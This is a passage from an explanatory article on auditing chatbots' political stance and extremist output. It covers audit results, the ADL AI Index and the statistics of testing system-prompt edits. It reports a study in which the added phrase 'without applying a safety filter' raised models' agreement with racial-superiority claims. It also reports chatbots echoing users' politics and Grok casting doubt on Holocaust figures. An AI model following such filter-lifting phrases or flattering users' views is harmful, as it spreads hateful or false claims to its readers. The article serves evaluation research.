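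The stance figures for the models that usually refused are based on few answers, 65 in Claude's case. Timoneda checked whether the findings would hold if every refused answer had gone the least favourable way, and only GPT-5.5's tendency to follow the user on abortion did. The refusal rates don't have this problem, but they depend on a broad definition of refusal, under which a careful summary of both sides counts the same as giving no answer. Models had also often shown a lean before the test question. By the time users last stated their views, DeepSeek's replies averaged 2.92 for strong conservatives and 6.91 for strong liberals, although it then declined most of the direct questions.

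All six models condemned Nazism to every kind of user, including one who expressed sympathy for the Nazi period, and pressing them made no difference. No average score was below 9.6 out of 10. On climate change, four models gave sceptics and believers almost the same answer, while Gemma refused to answer sceptics about half the time. Grok fully agreed with the sceptics in 22% of its answers to one group of them and 31% to the other, saying that the warming was mostly natural and the threat exaggerated. Its average score was 9.64 when it had no information about the user.

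Comparing Grok 3 in February 2026 with Grok 4.3 in July again shows that averages can hide changes in how a chatbot answers different groups. With refusals scored at 5, the two releases had similar averages on abortion, 5.10 and 4.72, but Grok 3's answers averaged 9.2 for strong liberals and 1.9 for moderate conservatives, mostly after the second press. Grok 4.3's answers no longer leaned toward liberals' views, averaging between 3.9 and 4.7 for those users, but they still averaged 3.58 for moderate conservatives and 0.83 for strong conservatives. The two releases also took positions with different groups. After the second press, Grok 3 had taken a position with 56% of strong liberals and 68% of moderate liberals, while Grok 4.3 had done so with 62% of moderate conservatives. This comparison is weaker evidence than the main results because it used one judge and the February conversations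 predate the study's registered plan.

### What makes a reply extremist

A shift to the left or right is a matter of degree, and reasonable people hold views all along the scale. Extremist output is better treated as a separate yes-or-no outcome. A reply can be counted as extremist if it endorses a movement that promotes violence or hatred against a group, praises the movement's leaders or acts, or presents its claims as true. A reply that only describes the movement, its beliefs or its appeal is not extremist, however unpleasant the content.

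Some cases fall near the line:

- A history answer quotes a Nazi slogan and explains who used it. This is description.
- A user requests a summary of an article that denies the Holocaust. "The author claims that the gas chambers never existed" describes the article. The same claim without "the author claims" spreads it.
- A novelist requests lines for a Nazi character. A scene is description, but a two-page speech that would work unchanged as a leaflet is propaganda in a costume.
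- Grok's remark in May 2025 that it was "skeptical" of six million deaths praised nobody. It still counts, because casting doubt on the number is one of the ways people spread Holocaust denial.
- Grok 4 Heavy's claim that its surname was "Hitler" was an embarrassing error, but it neither endorsed nor spread anything.

A reply can also fail to challenge an extremist claim without spreading it. Researchers should record such replies separately, because an edit asking for shorter answers could remove the rebuttals from Harbour's replies without making Harbour more likely to praise extremists.

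### The ADL AI Index

The best-known scores in this area combine these outcomes. The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American group that campaigns against antisemitism, ran more than 25,000 chats with six companies' models between August and October 2025. ADL's *Six Leading AI Models Show Varied Ability to Detect and Counter Antisemitism* (2026) reports that the chats included survey questions, open-ended prompts, multi-step conversations, document summaries and images, and that both people and AI models scored the results. JNS's *‘Early enough’ to stop artificial intelligence from having social media’s Jew-hatred problem* gives the overall scores out of 100: Claude 80, ChatGPT 57, DeepSeek 50, Gemini 49, Llama 31 and Grok 21.

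ADL's *AI Index* scores models on their ability to "detect and counter" antisemitic and extremist narratives, so a model loses points for saying too little as well as for saying something hateful. In one test, researchers asked for a summary of an article denying the Holocaust and talking points to support it. According to JNS, models scored higher if they refused and explained why, and lower if they complied. Grok's score of 21 therefore doesn't mean it produced antisemitic content in 79% of its chats.

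The format also mattered here. Gizmodo's *The CEO of the ADL Said Elon Musk Is the ‘Henry Ford’* reports that Grok scored perfectly on the survey questions about anti-Jewish bias and almost perfectly on those about anti-Zionist bias, but scored zero on 5 of the 15 tests in the Index. Grok was the lowest-scoring model, yet it would have looked safe on a test that used only survey questions.

The score also depends on ADL's own definitions. ADL divides the material into anti-Jewish, anti-Zionist and extremist content, and defines the anti-Zionist category as antisemitism "that targets Zionists or Zionism". People disagree sharply about where criticism of Zionism becomes antisemitism, and Gizmodo notes that the two are different. ADL found that models rebutted anti-Jewish tropes better than anti-Zionist ones. The models may be worse at recognising anti-Zionist hatred, or their answers may reflect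 a different boundary from ADL's, and a total score can't distinguish these explanations. Anyone using the Index to judge a prompt edit should keep the three categories separate and have raters with different views of the boundary score the disputed items.

The results may not hold in other languages either. The Jerusalem Post's *World's top AI platforms ignore or deny antisemitism in Persian* reports later ADL research in which the most widely used chatbots were all worse at identifying and rejecting antisemitism in Persian than in English.

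### Why small tests miss rare replies

ADL's prompts tend to elicit bad replies, so a test of manageable size can find them. Such replies are rare in ordinary use. Suppose an edit to the system prompt raises the share of extremist replies from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. In a sample of 1,000 replies under each version, the expected number of extremist replies is 0.1 before the edit and 1 after it. There is a 37% chance that the edited version produces none, and a single one would be only weak evidence that the edit had an effect.

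The number of replies needed in each arm is approximately

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\left[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two rates, 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and 0.84 sets the chance of detecting the effect (the test's *power*) at 80%. With 0.0001 and 0.001, the answer is about 10,600 replies per arm. Even then, the experimenter would be comparing roughly 1 bad reply with 11. The formula treats every reply as independent, and a test that repeats a few questions many times will need more.

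A product that gives a million replies a day would produce about 100 extremist ones before this edit and 1,000 after it. Users would find them within hours, but a careful test of 1,000 replies could easily include none.

A test that finds no cases sets only a loose upper limit on the true rate. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no cases in $n$ replies is $(1-p)^n$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$. Zero cases in 1,000 replies are therefore still compatible with a rate of 3 in 1,000, or 3,000 replies a day for a product that gives a million. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 replies with no cases. In Timoneda's audit, each model gave 150 answers about Nazism to the sympathetic user. If none of a model's answers failed, its true failure rate could still be as high as 2%, or higher if the three answers in a conversation tend to fail together.

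A very low rate of political bias across real traffic can still mean a much higher rate among political replies. OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT replies showed signs of political bias, but it acknowledges that most conversations have nothing to do with politics. If one reply in a hundred were political, up to 1% of political replies could show signs of bias.

The judge's mistakes matter more as the outcome gets rarer. A judge that wrongly flags 1 harmless reply in 1,000 would raise the two rates in the example to about 1.1 and 2 per 1,000, and the test would need about 30,000 replies per arm instead of 10,600. People can remove most of these false alarms by reading every flagged reply, since there would be only a few dozen. Someone also has to check a sample of the unflagged replies for extremist ones that the judge missed.

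## Measuring the effect and separating it from chance

Suppose Harbour's editor adds the sentence "Many of our readers distrust the mainstream media" to the system prompt. An experimenter asks Harbour each of 40 political questions ten times under the old prompt and ten times under the new one, always in a fresh conversation. A judge model scores the stance of every answer from 1 (far left) to 5 (far right), and refusals are counted separately. If there are no refusals, the experimenter has 800 scores and must work out how much the added sentence shifted them and whether a shift of that size could be due to chance.

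### Choosing a measure

For each item $i$, let $\bar{y}_i^{A}$ be the average score under the old prompt and $\bar{y}_i^{B}$ the average under the new one. The difference between them, $d_i$, is the item's shift, and the *mean shift* is the average over all $N$ items:

$$D = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} d_i, \qquad d_i = \bar{y}_i^{B}-\bar{y}_i^{A}$$

The mean shift shows whether the edit pushed Harbour towards one side overall. If three answers in ten moved one step to the right and the rest stayed the same, the mean shift would be 0.3.

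Opposite shifts can cancel in this average, as with Grok's answers in the New York Times replay. If 20 questions about the economy each move 0.8 points to the right and 20 about social issues each move 0.8 points to the left, $D$ is exactly zero, even though Harbour's answer to every question has changed. The average absolute shift, $\frac{1}{N}\sum |d_i|$, is 0.8, which reveals the change. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, encountered this problem when testing whether further training had made models less safe. An overall score across seven traits did not move, although two of the traits had clearly shifted.

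The *flip rate* is the share of items on which the average answer crosses the midpoint:

$$F = \frac{1}{N}\,\#\left\{\, i : (\bar{y}_i^{A}-3)(\bar{y}_i^{B}-3) < 0 \,\right\}$$

Counting flips measures how often readers would now hear the opposite recommendation, which matters to them. But the count depends heavily on where the answers started. A move from 2.9 to 3.1 counts as a flip, while the much larger move from 1.2 to 2.8 doesn't.

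An edit can also change the mix of answers to a question without changing their average. Suppose Harbour always scored 3 on rent caps under the old prompt, and under the new one scores 1 half the time and 5 the other half. The mean shift is zero and there is no flip, yet no reader gets the old answer any more. To detect this, the experimenter compares the whole distributions. If $p_k$ and $q_k$ are the shares of answers with score $k$ under the two prompts, the *total variation distance* is

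$$TV = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{k=1}^{5} |p_k - q_k|$$

It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no score in common, and here it is 1. It would also be 1 if every answer had moved from 3 to 4, because it doesn't depend on how far apart the scores are. The *earth mover's distance* does, because it is the smallest average distance the answers would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. It is 2 points in the rent-cap example and 1 point if every 3 becomes a 4.

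The last measure, the *spread across paraphrases*, requires several phrasings of the same edit. If phrasing $j$ produces a mean shift of $D_j$, the spread is the standard deviation of the $D_j$. It shows how much the result depends on the experimenter's choice of words.

### The noise baseline

Noise pushes all of these measures except the mean shift above zero, even if the edit has no effect. Suppose repeated answers to one item under one prompt have a standard deviation of 0.7. With ten answers per run, two runs of the same prompt will differ by about 0.25 points on a typical item. If an item's true average is 3.1, its two measured averages will fall on opposite sides of the midpoint in about three pairs of runs out of ten. An edit reported to have "moved answers by a quarter of a point on average" could therefore have had no effect.

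The remedy is to run the old prompt twice and compute every measure on the two runs, as in the real comparison, which gives the *noise baseline*. Kaplan did this with 40 arms, mostly differently trained versions of two small models. On questions about whether a model would seek more power or resources than its task required, two samples from the same arm typically differed by about 3 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of the 40 arms, as expected by chance. This checks the statistics as well as the model. If 15 of the 40 intervals had excluded zero, the intervals would have been too narrow.

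The two baseline runs should use the same prompt but differ in every other way that the real arms do. Kaplan's readings of one unmodified model varied by up to 3 points between servers, so a baseline from a single server would understate the noise in a comparison that spans two. Mixing the requests for all arms at random, as pollsters do, avoids this problem.

Passing the baseline shows only that chance didn't produce the difference, and with many replicates even a trivial difference can pass. *Testing for LLM response differences* (2025) compares answers to a question that names the statistician R. A. Fisher with and without dots after the initials. With enough repeats, a standard test correctly concludes that the two sets of answers differ, even though the dots are irrelevant. The paper therefore recommends checking whether a difference exceeds what a set of irrelevant rewordings produces.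 For a system prompt, placebo edits can serve as that set, and a political edit has to shift the answers more than both the placebo edits and repeated runs of the same prompt do.

### Forty items or four hundred answers

Suppose the mean shift in Harbour's answers is 0.3 and the 40 item shifts have a standard deviation of 0.8. The standard error, which is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value, is

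$$\frac{0.8}{\sqrt{40}} = 0.126$$

The shift is 2.4 times its standard error. If the edit had no effect on questions of this kind, chance would produce a shift at least that large about once in 40 tries.

The most common mistake is to treat the 400 answers in each arm as 400 independent pieces of evidence. If the individual scores have a standard deviation of 1.2, the calculation becomes

$$1.2 \times \sqrt{\frac{1}{400}+\frac{1}{400}} = 0.085$$

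The ratio is now 3.5, and chance seems to produce such a result only about once in 2,500 tries. The data are the same, but the second calculation treats the ten answers about rent caps as if they were about ten different subjects.

Barr, Levy and colleagues (2013), in *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing*, explain the mistake with an invented pet-food company that tests two recipes on only seven cats. Each day for 28 days, its expert gives one cat the first recipe in the morning and the second in the evening, and weighs what it eats. The cats eat more of the second recipe over the 56 meals, and a standard test gives a *p*-value of 0.09. The repeated meals provide a good deal of information about those seven cats, but the company needs to know what other cats will prefer.

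The gap between the right and wrong standard errors can be larger than in Harbour's case. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for analysing model tests, puts it at more than a factor of three in some evaluations. Extra replicates widen it. If $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the items' true shifts, $\sigma$ the standard deviation of repeated answers to one item, and $R$ the number of replicates per arm, then

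$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\left(\tau^2 + \frac{2\sigma^2}{R}\right)}$$

Replicates reduce only the second term. With $\sigma = 0.7$, the example implies a $\tau$ of about 0.74, and different designs would give these results for a shift of 0.3:

| Items | Answers per item in each arm | Total requests | Standard error | Shift divided by standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 80 | 0.195 | 1.5 |
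| 40 | 10 | 800 | 0.126 | 2.4 |
| 40 | 100 | 8,000 | 0.117 | 2.6 |
| 80 | 10 | 1,600 | 0.089 | 3.4 |

The first few replicates are useful, but after that, doubling the number of items helps more than collecting ten times as many answers to the existing items. At 100 replicates, the mistaken calculation would give a ratio of 11.

If someone cares only about these 40 questions, for example because they make up a fixed voter questionnaire, the items are not a sample from a larger set. $\tau$ then drops out of the formula, and the standard error is 0.05. The mistaken figure of 0.085 is too small for a claim about political questions in general. It is also too large for a claim about these 40, because it includes differences between items that cancel when the experimenter compares each item with itself.

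The simplest correct analysis averages each item's answers within each arm, subtracts one average from the other, and treats the 40 differences as the data. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for these paired differences and for items that come in groups, such as five questions about the same bill. A *mixed-effects model* analyzes all the answers at once by estimating how much items vary. It must let the edit's effect differ between items. If only their starting positions can differ, the model repeats the original mistake, and Barr and colleagues found that such models can have "catastrophically high" rates of false positives.

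The standard error also determines how large a shift a study could miss. An experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 2.8 standard errors, which is 0.35 points with Harbour's 40 items, so it would miss a true shift of 0.3 about a third of the time. A study that detects no shift should report how large an effect remains plausible. For this, Kaplan uses the smallest range around zero that contains the whole 90% confidence interval. If Harbour's mean shift had been 0.05, that range would extend 0.26 points either way, which would be too wide to show that the sentence is harmless.

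Such a bound applies only to the settings tested. One of Kaplan's models, trained on data that was three-quarters bad medical advice, seemed unchanged when it reasoned step by step before answering. With reasoning switched off, it gave acceptable answers to the questions about power and resources 30 percentage points less often than the same model trained on good advice.

### One wording or any wording with that meaning

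So far the analysis supports a claim only about the exact sentence tested. That is enough if Harbour's publisher wants to know whether to keep the sentence. A researcher usually wants to make a broader claim, such as "telling a chatbot that its readers distrust the media moves its answers to the right". But the tested sentence is only one of many ways to tell the chatbot this, and another, such as "A lot of our audience is sceptical of mainstream news", might have had a different effect.

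The psychologist Herbert Clark described the error of ignoring this in 1973 and called it the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy". Psychologists of the time compared, say, how fast people read two kinds of word, and tested whether the result would hold for other people but not whether it would hold for other words. Statisticians call a factor *fixed* if the researcher cares only about the versions in the experiment and *random* if those versions stand for a larger set. Clark objected that researchers treated their words as fixed and then drew conclusions about language in general. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) applies the same criticism to tests of language models.

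Testing many people doesn't make up for using too few names. Mitterer (2022), in *A “names-as-fixed-effect fallacy” in studies of name-based racial discrimination*, reanalysed an experiment that had sent emails to more than 250,000 Americans under names associated with Black or White people. The original analysis found that senders with Black names got fewer replies, with a *p*-value below 0.0001. But the experiment used only ten names, and reply rates varied among names of the same group by nearly as much as the average gap between the groups. When Mitterer treated the names as a sample of possible names, the *p*-value rose to 0.087 for the general public and 0.155 for elected officials. Ten names are too few to establish discrimination this way, though the reanalysis doesn't show that discrimination is absent.

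The same arithmetic applies to a prompt edit. If phrasings of the edit differ in their effects with a standard deviation of $\sigma_w$, and the experimenter tests $M$ of them on the same $N$ items, the standard error for the broader claim is roughly

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_d^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{M}}$$

where $\sigma_d$ is the standard deviation of the item shifts, 0.8 in the example. Suppose $\sigma_w$ is 0.3. With one phrasing, the standard error is 0.33 and the shift of 0.3 is smaller than its own error. A thousand items would only bring the error down to 0.30. Six phrasings with the original 40 items bring it down to 0.18, and twenty to 0.14. An experiment with a single phrasing can't even estimate $\sigma_w$, so its data give no warning of the problem.

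More data can make a confidence interval less reliable when all the scores come from one judge model and one wording of its instructions. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, had three judge models, each with five wordings of its instructions, score pairs of chatbot answers on which people had already voted. An ordinary 95% confidence interval based on one judge and one wording should contain the average over all judges and wordings 95% of the time. It came reasonably close with 100 pairs but did so only 78% of the time with 2,000, because the interval had narrowed around the result for that one judge and wording. In Messing's applications to safety and ideology, ordinary standard errors were 53 to 70% smaller than the corrected ones.

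### Helm and Priebe's permutation test

In Helm and Priebe's sneaker experiment, standard tests kept detecting differences between two sets of messages that advertised the same product. The experiment applies to prompt edits if we treat the simulated shoppers as political questions and the rewordings of the message as phrasings of an edit.

In their statistical model, shopper $i$ has a usual chance $p_i$ of saying yes, and phrasing $j$ changes it to $p_{ij}$:

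$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = \log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i} + u_j + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $u_j$ is the effect of phrasing $j$ that all shoppers share, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is its effect specific to shopper $i$. Averaging over many shoppers removes the individual effects but not the shared one. Helm and Priebe call the shared part of the variance $\rho$. They estimated it for nine of their ten models (the tenth always said yes). The estimates ranged from 0.09 to 0.48, and they could rule out zero for all nine.

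The shared push distorts the *sign test*, which counts how many shoppers prefer each set of messages. If there is no real difference, 50 shoppers should split roughly evenly. But if one set happens to contain slightly more appealing phrasings, most shoppers will lean towards it. The count may then come out at 40 to 10, which looks like overwhelming evidence of a real difference even though the same accident of phrasing influenced all 50 shoppers. Adding shoppers makes this worse. For a Mistral model with 14 billion parameters, the false positive rate rose from 20% with 10 shoppers to 59% with 50, when it should have been 5%.

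The equations as printed don't quite support this explanation. They give the two messages the same values of $u_j$ and $\varepsilon_{ij}$, which would cancel in the comparison and leave the sign test valid. The explanation works once the equations allow for the experiment's two sets containing different phrasings, each with its own effect.

Helm and Priebe's alternative treats the phrasing as the unit of evidence. Adapted to Harbour, each phrasing of the political sentence needs a partner, such as a placebo of similar length, and the test runs as follows:

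1. For each pair, compute the difference between the political and the placebo version, averaged over all items and replicates.
2. Average these differences over the pairs.
3. Reverse the sign of some of the differences and compute the average again. If the political content has no effect, the labels "political" and "placebo" are arbitrary, and any pattern of signs was equally likely.
4. Repeat for every possible pattern. The *p*-value is the share of patterns whose average is at least as far from zero as the real one.

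With $M$ pairs there are $2^M$ possible sign patterns. The result is most extreme when all the differences point the same way, and only two patterns are that extreme, the original and its exact reverse. The smallest possible two-sided *p*-value is therefore $2/2^M$. With five pairs this is 2/32, or 0.0625, so no result can be significant at the usual 0.05 level. Significance requires at least six pairs, which can give a *p*-value as low as 2/64, or 0.031, but a single pair that points the other way raises it to at least 0.0625.

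One of the paper's theorems states that, for "any fixed" number of phrasings, the test becomes certain to detect a real effect as the number of shoppers grows. This is wrong for five or fewer phrasings, because an exact test at the 0.05 level can then never detect an effect, however many shoppers there are. The proof assumes that the threshold for significance settles below the size of the true effect, but with five phrasings it settles at exactly that size. With six or more, the theorem holds for the equations as printed. The theorem also fails if each message has its own pushes, as in the experiment, because adding shoppers doesn't average those away.

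The published results fit this objection better than the theorem. They show how often the test detected a preference between sneakers and boots, here with 50 shoppers:

| Model | 5 phrasings, 5 replicates | 5 phrasings, 20 replicates | 20 phrasings, 5 replicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 8B | 16% | 16% | 67% |
| Mistral 14B | 49% | 49% | 100% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 66% | 67% | 100% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 28% | 29% | 90% |

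With five phrasings, increasing the number of shoppers from 10 to 50 barely raised the rates. They would have been zero under an exact two-sided test. The published procedure samples sign patterns at random, so an estimated *p*-value can fall below 0.05 by chance. That would explain a rate of 66% only if the sample was very small.

The two right-hand columns use the same number of requests, and adding phrasings is clearly the better use of them. Part of the advantage comes from avoiding the limit on five pairs, but the formula for the standard error gives the same ranking whenever phrasings differ much in their effects. The advice to also prioritize phrasings over shoppers is less safe for political tests. Helm and Priebe's equations give every shopper the same underlying preference between the products, whereas an edit may change answers on taxes but not on abortion, so a political test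 needs many items as well as many phrasings.

Awuni, Gyening and Owusu (2026), in *AfriSyCo*, show how much an effect can vary with phrasing. They asked seven models factual questions in six African languages, then named a wrong option to models that had answered correctly. Calling that option correct, rather than just possible, made models more likely to choose it by 42.5 percentage points with the phrasing "Correct answer:", 28.5 with the nearly identical "The correct answer is", and 20.1 with a third phrasing.

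Awuni and colleagues had 1,415 observations but only 100 separate questions, so they based their confidence interval on the questions. The average effect was 30.4 points, with an interval from 28.4 to 32.3. When they also let the choice of phrasing vary, the interval widened to between 20.7 and 42.0. They acknowledge that even this is too narrow, because they tested only three phrasings and can infer little about others from them. A conventional interval treating the three phrasings' results as the sample would run from about 2 to 58.

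### Testing many topics

Opposite shifts on different topics can cancel in the overall mean, so an experimenter will want to test each topic separately, but every extra test adds another chance of a false positive. If an edit has no effect and the experimenter tests ten topics at the 0.05 level, the chance that at least one looks significant is about 40%, assuming the tests are independent. With twenty topics, it is about 64%.

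The usual correction, Bonferroni, divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests, so each of ten topics needs a *p*-value of 0.005 or less. Holm's method gives the same protection against false positives and misses fewer real effects. It compares the smallest *p*-value with 0.05/10, the next smallest with 0.05/9, and so on, and stops at the first one that exceeds its threshold.

Both corrections require a lot of data. Splitting Harbour's 40 items across ten topics would leave four per topic. If the items' shifts still have a standard deviation of 0.8, a topic would need a mean shift of about 1.3 points to pass the ordinary threshold and 3 points to pass the corrected one, on a scale only four points long. The permutation test would also need more phrasings, because it cannot produce a *p*-value as low as 0.005 with fewer than nine pairs.

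Running fewer statistical tests is often better. A single test can check whether shifts differ more between topics than between items on the same topic, which would reveal an edit that moves economic answers right and social answers left. Researchers can also choose one or two main comparisons in advance. *Lumen-bench* (2026), a multilingual safety test, makes four main comparisons between languages within each prompt, corrects for that number, and labels its other significance tests supplementary.

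A topic that stands out only after the results are in needs to be retested with new questions. In Kaplan's first run, self-interest was one of the two traits that changed most, with acceptable answers falling by about 18 points. Kaplan then wrote new questions for it, and the drop was 12 points. Some shrinkage is normal, because the largest of several noisy results is usually large partly by luck.

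Unreported choices also count as comparisons. An experimenter who tries three judge models and four phrasings has twelve possible results, and may publish the most striking one without mentioning the others. Messing cites a re-evaluation of studies that used language models to label data, which found that someone who wanted a particular result could have reversed the direction of 68% of the statistically significant effects by choosing the labelling model and prompt.

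## How far prompts move political answers

Rewording an instruction usually changes a large model's political answers only slightly, while a page-long description of a Marxist or a nationalist can move them across most of the scale. Researchers have studied both kinds of change in some detail. They know much less about changes between the two, which would usually include a one-line edit to a company's system prompt.

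### Paraphrases and formatting

In *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026) had language models vote on nearly 16,000 real motions from the Dutch, Norwegian and Spanish parliaments. The system prompt only told the models to vote for or against the motion and answer with nothing else. The models' votes agreed most with those of left-wing and green parties, and least with those of far-right parties such as the PVV in the Netherlands and Vox in Spain.

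For the Dutch and Norwegian motions, Chen and colleagues also tried five variants of the instruction. One added detail, one reversed the order of the two answers, and three replaced "for" and "against" with other pairs of words. Small models such as Mistral-7B and Falcon3-7B changed their vote on a noticeable share of the motions, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini rarely did. Each model's overall pattern of agreement with the parties hardly changed, since flips in opposite directions can cancel out. One variant asked whether a motion was "favorable" or "detrimental", which is not strictly the same question, since a politician can think a proposal beneficial but vote against it because of its cost.

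Chen and colleagues set the temperature to zero, which makes single flips look more dramatic than they are. Suppose a model has a 55% chance of voting for a motion under one wording and a 45% chance under another. At a temperature of 1, that is a shift of ten percentage points. At zero, the model always gives the likelier answer, so its vote flips. The two GPT models put almost all their probability on one answer for most motions. A rewording could have affected them as strongly as it did the small models without bringing them near 50%, where their votes would flip.

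Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, gave the Political Compass Test to eight open models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. For each model and persona, they used 300 combinations of language, instruction wording, answer labels, option order and other prompt features. They read the probability of each answer directly from the model, so random sampling added no noise to the results.

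Nearly all these features had a measurable effect in every model except the smallest. Language had one of the largest effects, often shifting a score by 0.5 to 0.8 points on a scale from −10 to 10. Gemma 3 12B, one of the larger models, scored −2.73 on the economic scale without a persona, which puts it on the left. A shift of 0.8 points would change how far left it appears but would not put it on the right.

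Option order can distort a score much more than that. A model that always picked the first option, "strongly disagree", would score 4.36 points towards the authoritarian end of the social scale, because the social statements are unevenly split between those where agreement counts as libertarian and those where it counts as authoritarian. Debevc and colleagues cancelled this distortion by averaging over four arrangements of the options and their labels.

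### Arguments, languages and party names

In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) asked nine models about 24 issues, including Kashmir, Crimea and women's rights. They worded each question three ways and took the majority answer as the model's stance. They then changed the questions in four ways that went beyond rewording and counted how often the stance changed.

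| Change to the question | Stances that changed | Share of those tested |
|---|---|---|
| A brief argument for the opposite side | 45 of 216 | 21% |
| Brief arguments for both sides | 37 of 216 | 17% |
| The question turned round, for example from "justified" to "unjustified" | 27 of 216 | 13% |
| Translation into a language of the countries concerned | 30 of 126 | 24% |

Mistral-7B changed its stance at least once on 19 of the 24 issues, and Grok-3-mini on only 5. In 118 of the 216 combinations of model and issue, nothing the researchers tried changed the model's stance. Translation mattered most in disputes between countries with different languages, where the stance reversed between the two languages in 36.7% of cases. GPT-4o-mini, for example, supported Greece's claim to the Aegean islands when asked in Greek and Turkey's when asked in Turkish.

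Some of these changes are probably due to chance, because each model answered each wording only once, at a temperature of 0.9. Suppose a model would say yes 60% of the time however the researchers asked. The majority of three answers would then be yes about 65% of the time. The original stance and the four later ones would all agree on only 12% of such issues, so the model would seem to change its stance on the other 88%. A model that says yes 90% of the time would seem to change its stance on 13%. Mistral may therefore have changed its stance on 19 issues more because its answers vary randomly than because it is easy to persuade.

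A chatbot's stance can also change less than a switch from yes to no suggests. When asked whether demands for democracy triggered the Arab Spring, GPT-5 answered yes and added that unemployment and corruption had intensified the anger. Given a short counterargument, it answered no, explaining that corruption and unemployment had driven the protests and that democracy was a means to address them. Both answers include much the same causes but rank them differently.

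All of these changes were to the user's question. Chen and colleagues instead changed the system prompt by adding a party's name to the voting instruction. For example, "the following motion" became "the following motion from VOX", while the motion itself stayed the same. Their index is the share of "for" votes with the name minus the share without it. If naming a party turned 8 votes in 100 from "for" to "against" and 3 the other way, the index would be −5%.

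Naming a right-wing party as the sponsor reduced support for a motion more consistently than naming any other party, especially in GPT-4o mini and Llama3-8B. But naming any party can have an effect. DeepSeek-7B became less willing to support a motion when the prompt named almost any Spanish party, and Llama2-7B generally became more willing. The differences between parties are therefore better evidence of a political effect than the difference between naming a party and naming none. Even those differences aren't necessarily a fault, since a human voter might also treat a motion's sponsor as a clue to its purpose.

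Debevc and colleagues found a much more worrying effect when they added a short instruction to the user's message to accept the statement's premise "without applying a safety filter". In an English test where models wrote an answer before choosing an option, this addition raised agreement with a statement of racial superiority by an average of 1.32 steps, on a scale where three steps separate "strongly disagree" from "strongly agree". Agreement rose in all 12 model versions tested. The addition also raised agreement that a one-party state has an efficiency advantage by 1.22 steps, and agreement with a statement about astrology by 1.20.

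The astrology result suggests that the addition made models more willing to accept whatever they were reading, rather than moving them towards one ideology. These three statements showed some of the largest changes the researchers found when looking through the results, so a new test would probably find smaller ones. Still, if Harbour's readers complained about being corrected, an editor might add "Do not challenge the reader's premises" to make it more polite, and that could make Harbour agree with racist claims.

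### Instructions to be neutral

Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, describes an experiment in which the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 political questions to 24 models and had ordinary Americans judge the answers. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 people made 180,126 judgements. On 18 of the 30 questions, they saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning, and Democrats generally agreed with Republicans about the direction.

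A short instruction to be neutral made the answers seem less slanted, particularly to Republicans. People also rated the neutral answers as better and trusted them more. On the death penalty, the answer from a Google model given the instruction included strong arguments for both sides and the fact that the states remain divided. The neutral answers more often contained words such as "balance", "careful" and "complex".

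This is good evidence about what readers perceive, which matters to a company that wants both sides to trust its product. It is weaker evidence about the content of the answers, because they can sound more careful while still favouring the same side. Hall also warns that how neutral an answer seems does not show whether it is right.

Debevc and colleagues' results show that telling a model to answer as a centrist can make its answers milder without much changing their political direction. With this instruction, the share of the largest Gemma model's answers at the extremes of the scale fell from 61% to 21% on economic questions and from 57% to 26% on social ones. But the share pointing in the left-libertarian direction fell only from 71% to 64% on economic questions and rose from 70% to 71% on social ones.

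Phan and colleagues tested an instruction that Anthropic uses, its published text on political even-handedness. They added a version of it to requests sent to Claude Opus 4.7 through the developer interface and compared the model's answers with and without it.

| | Without the text | With the text |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness Consistency | 64.3% | 52.4% |
| Sentiment Consistency | 39.3% | 50.8% |
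| Average of the two | 51.8% | 51.6% |

The rhetoric about paired subjects became more similar, but many answers that had fully met the user's request now met it only in part. The gain and the loss almost cancelled out in the average.

Anthropic may have intended some of the loss in helpfulness. The Fable 5.1 version of the text tells the model to end a one-sided case with opposing views, and the judge in this test marks down answers that add caveats or present both sides without settling on one. These additions may annoy a student who has to argue one side in a debate but may help a voter who asks the same question out of curiosity.

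Phan and colleagues conclude that a prompt can't replace training. They trained a small Qwen model to be both consistent and helpful, which raised its helpfulness score from 51.6% to 95.1% and its sentiment score from 20.9% to 61.5%. This shows that the two goals don't have to conflict. The results don't directly compare training with prompting, because the researchers trained one model and prompted another, and the training rewarded much the same qualities that the test measured.

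### Personas

Prompts that give a model a persona shift its political answers the most. In *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (2026) wrote 12 system prompts of 70 to 250 words, each describing a person with firm political views. Three personas leaned economically left, three economically right, three socially libertarian and three socially authoritarian, and each set ranged from moderate to extreme. Seven models from different companies, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.3, answered 70 statements ten times under each persona and ten times without one, giving 63,700 responses.

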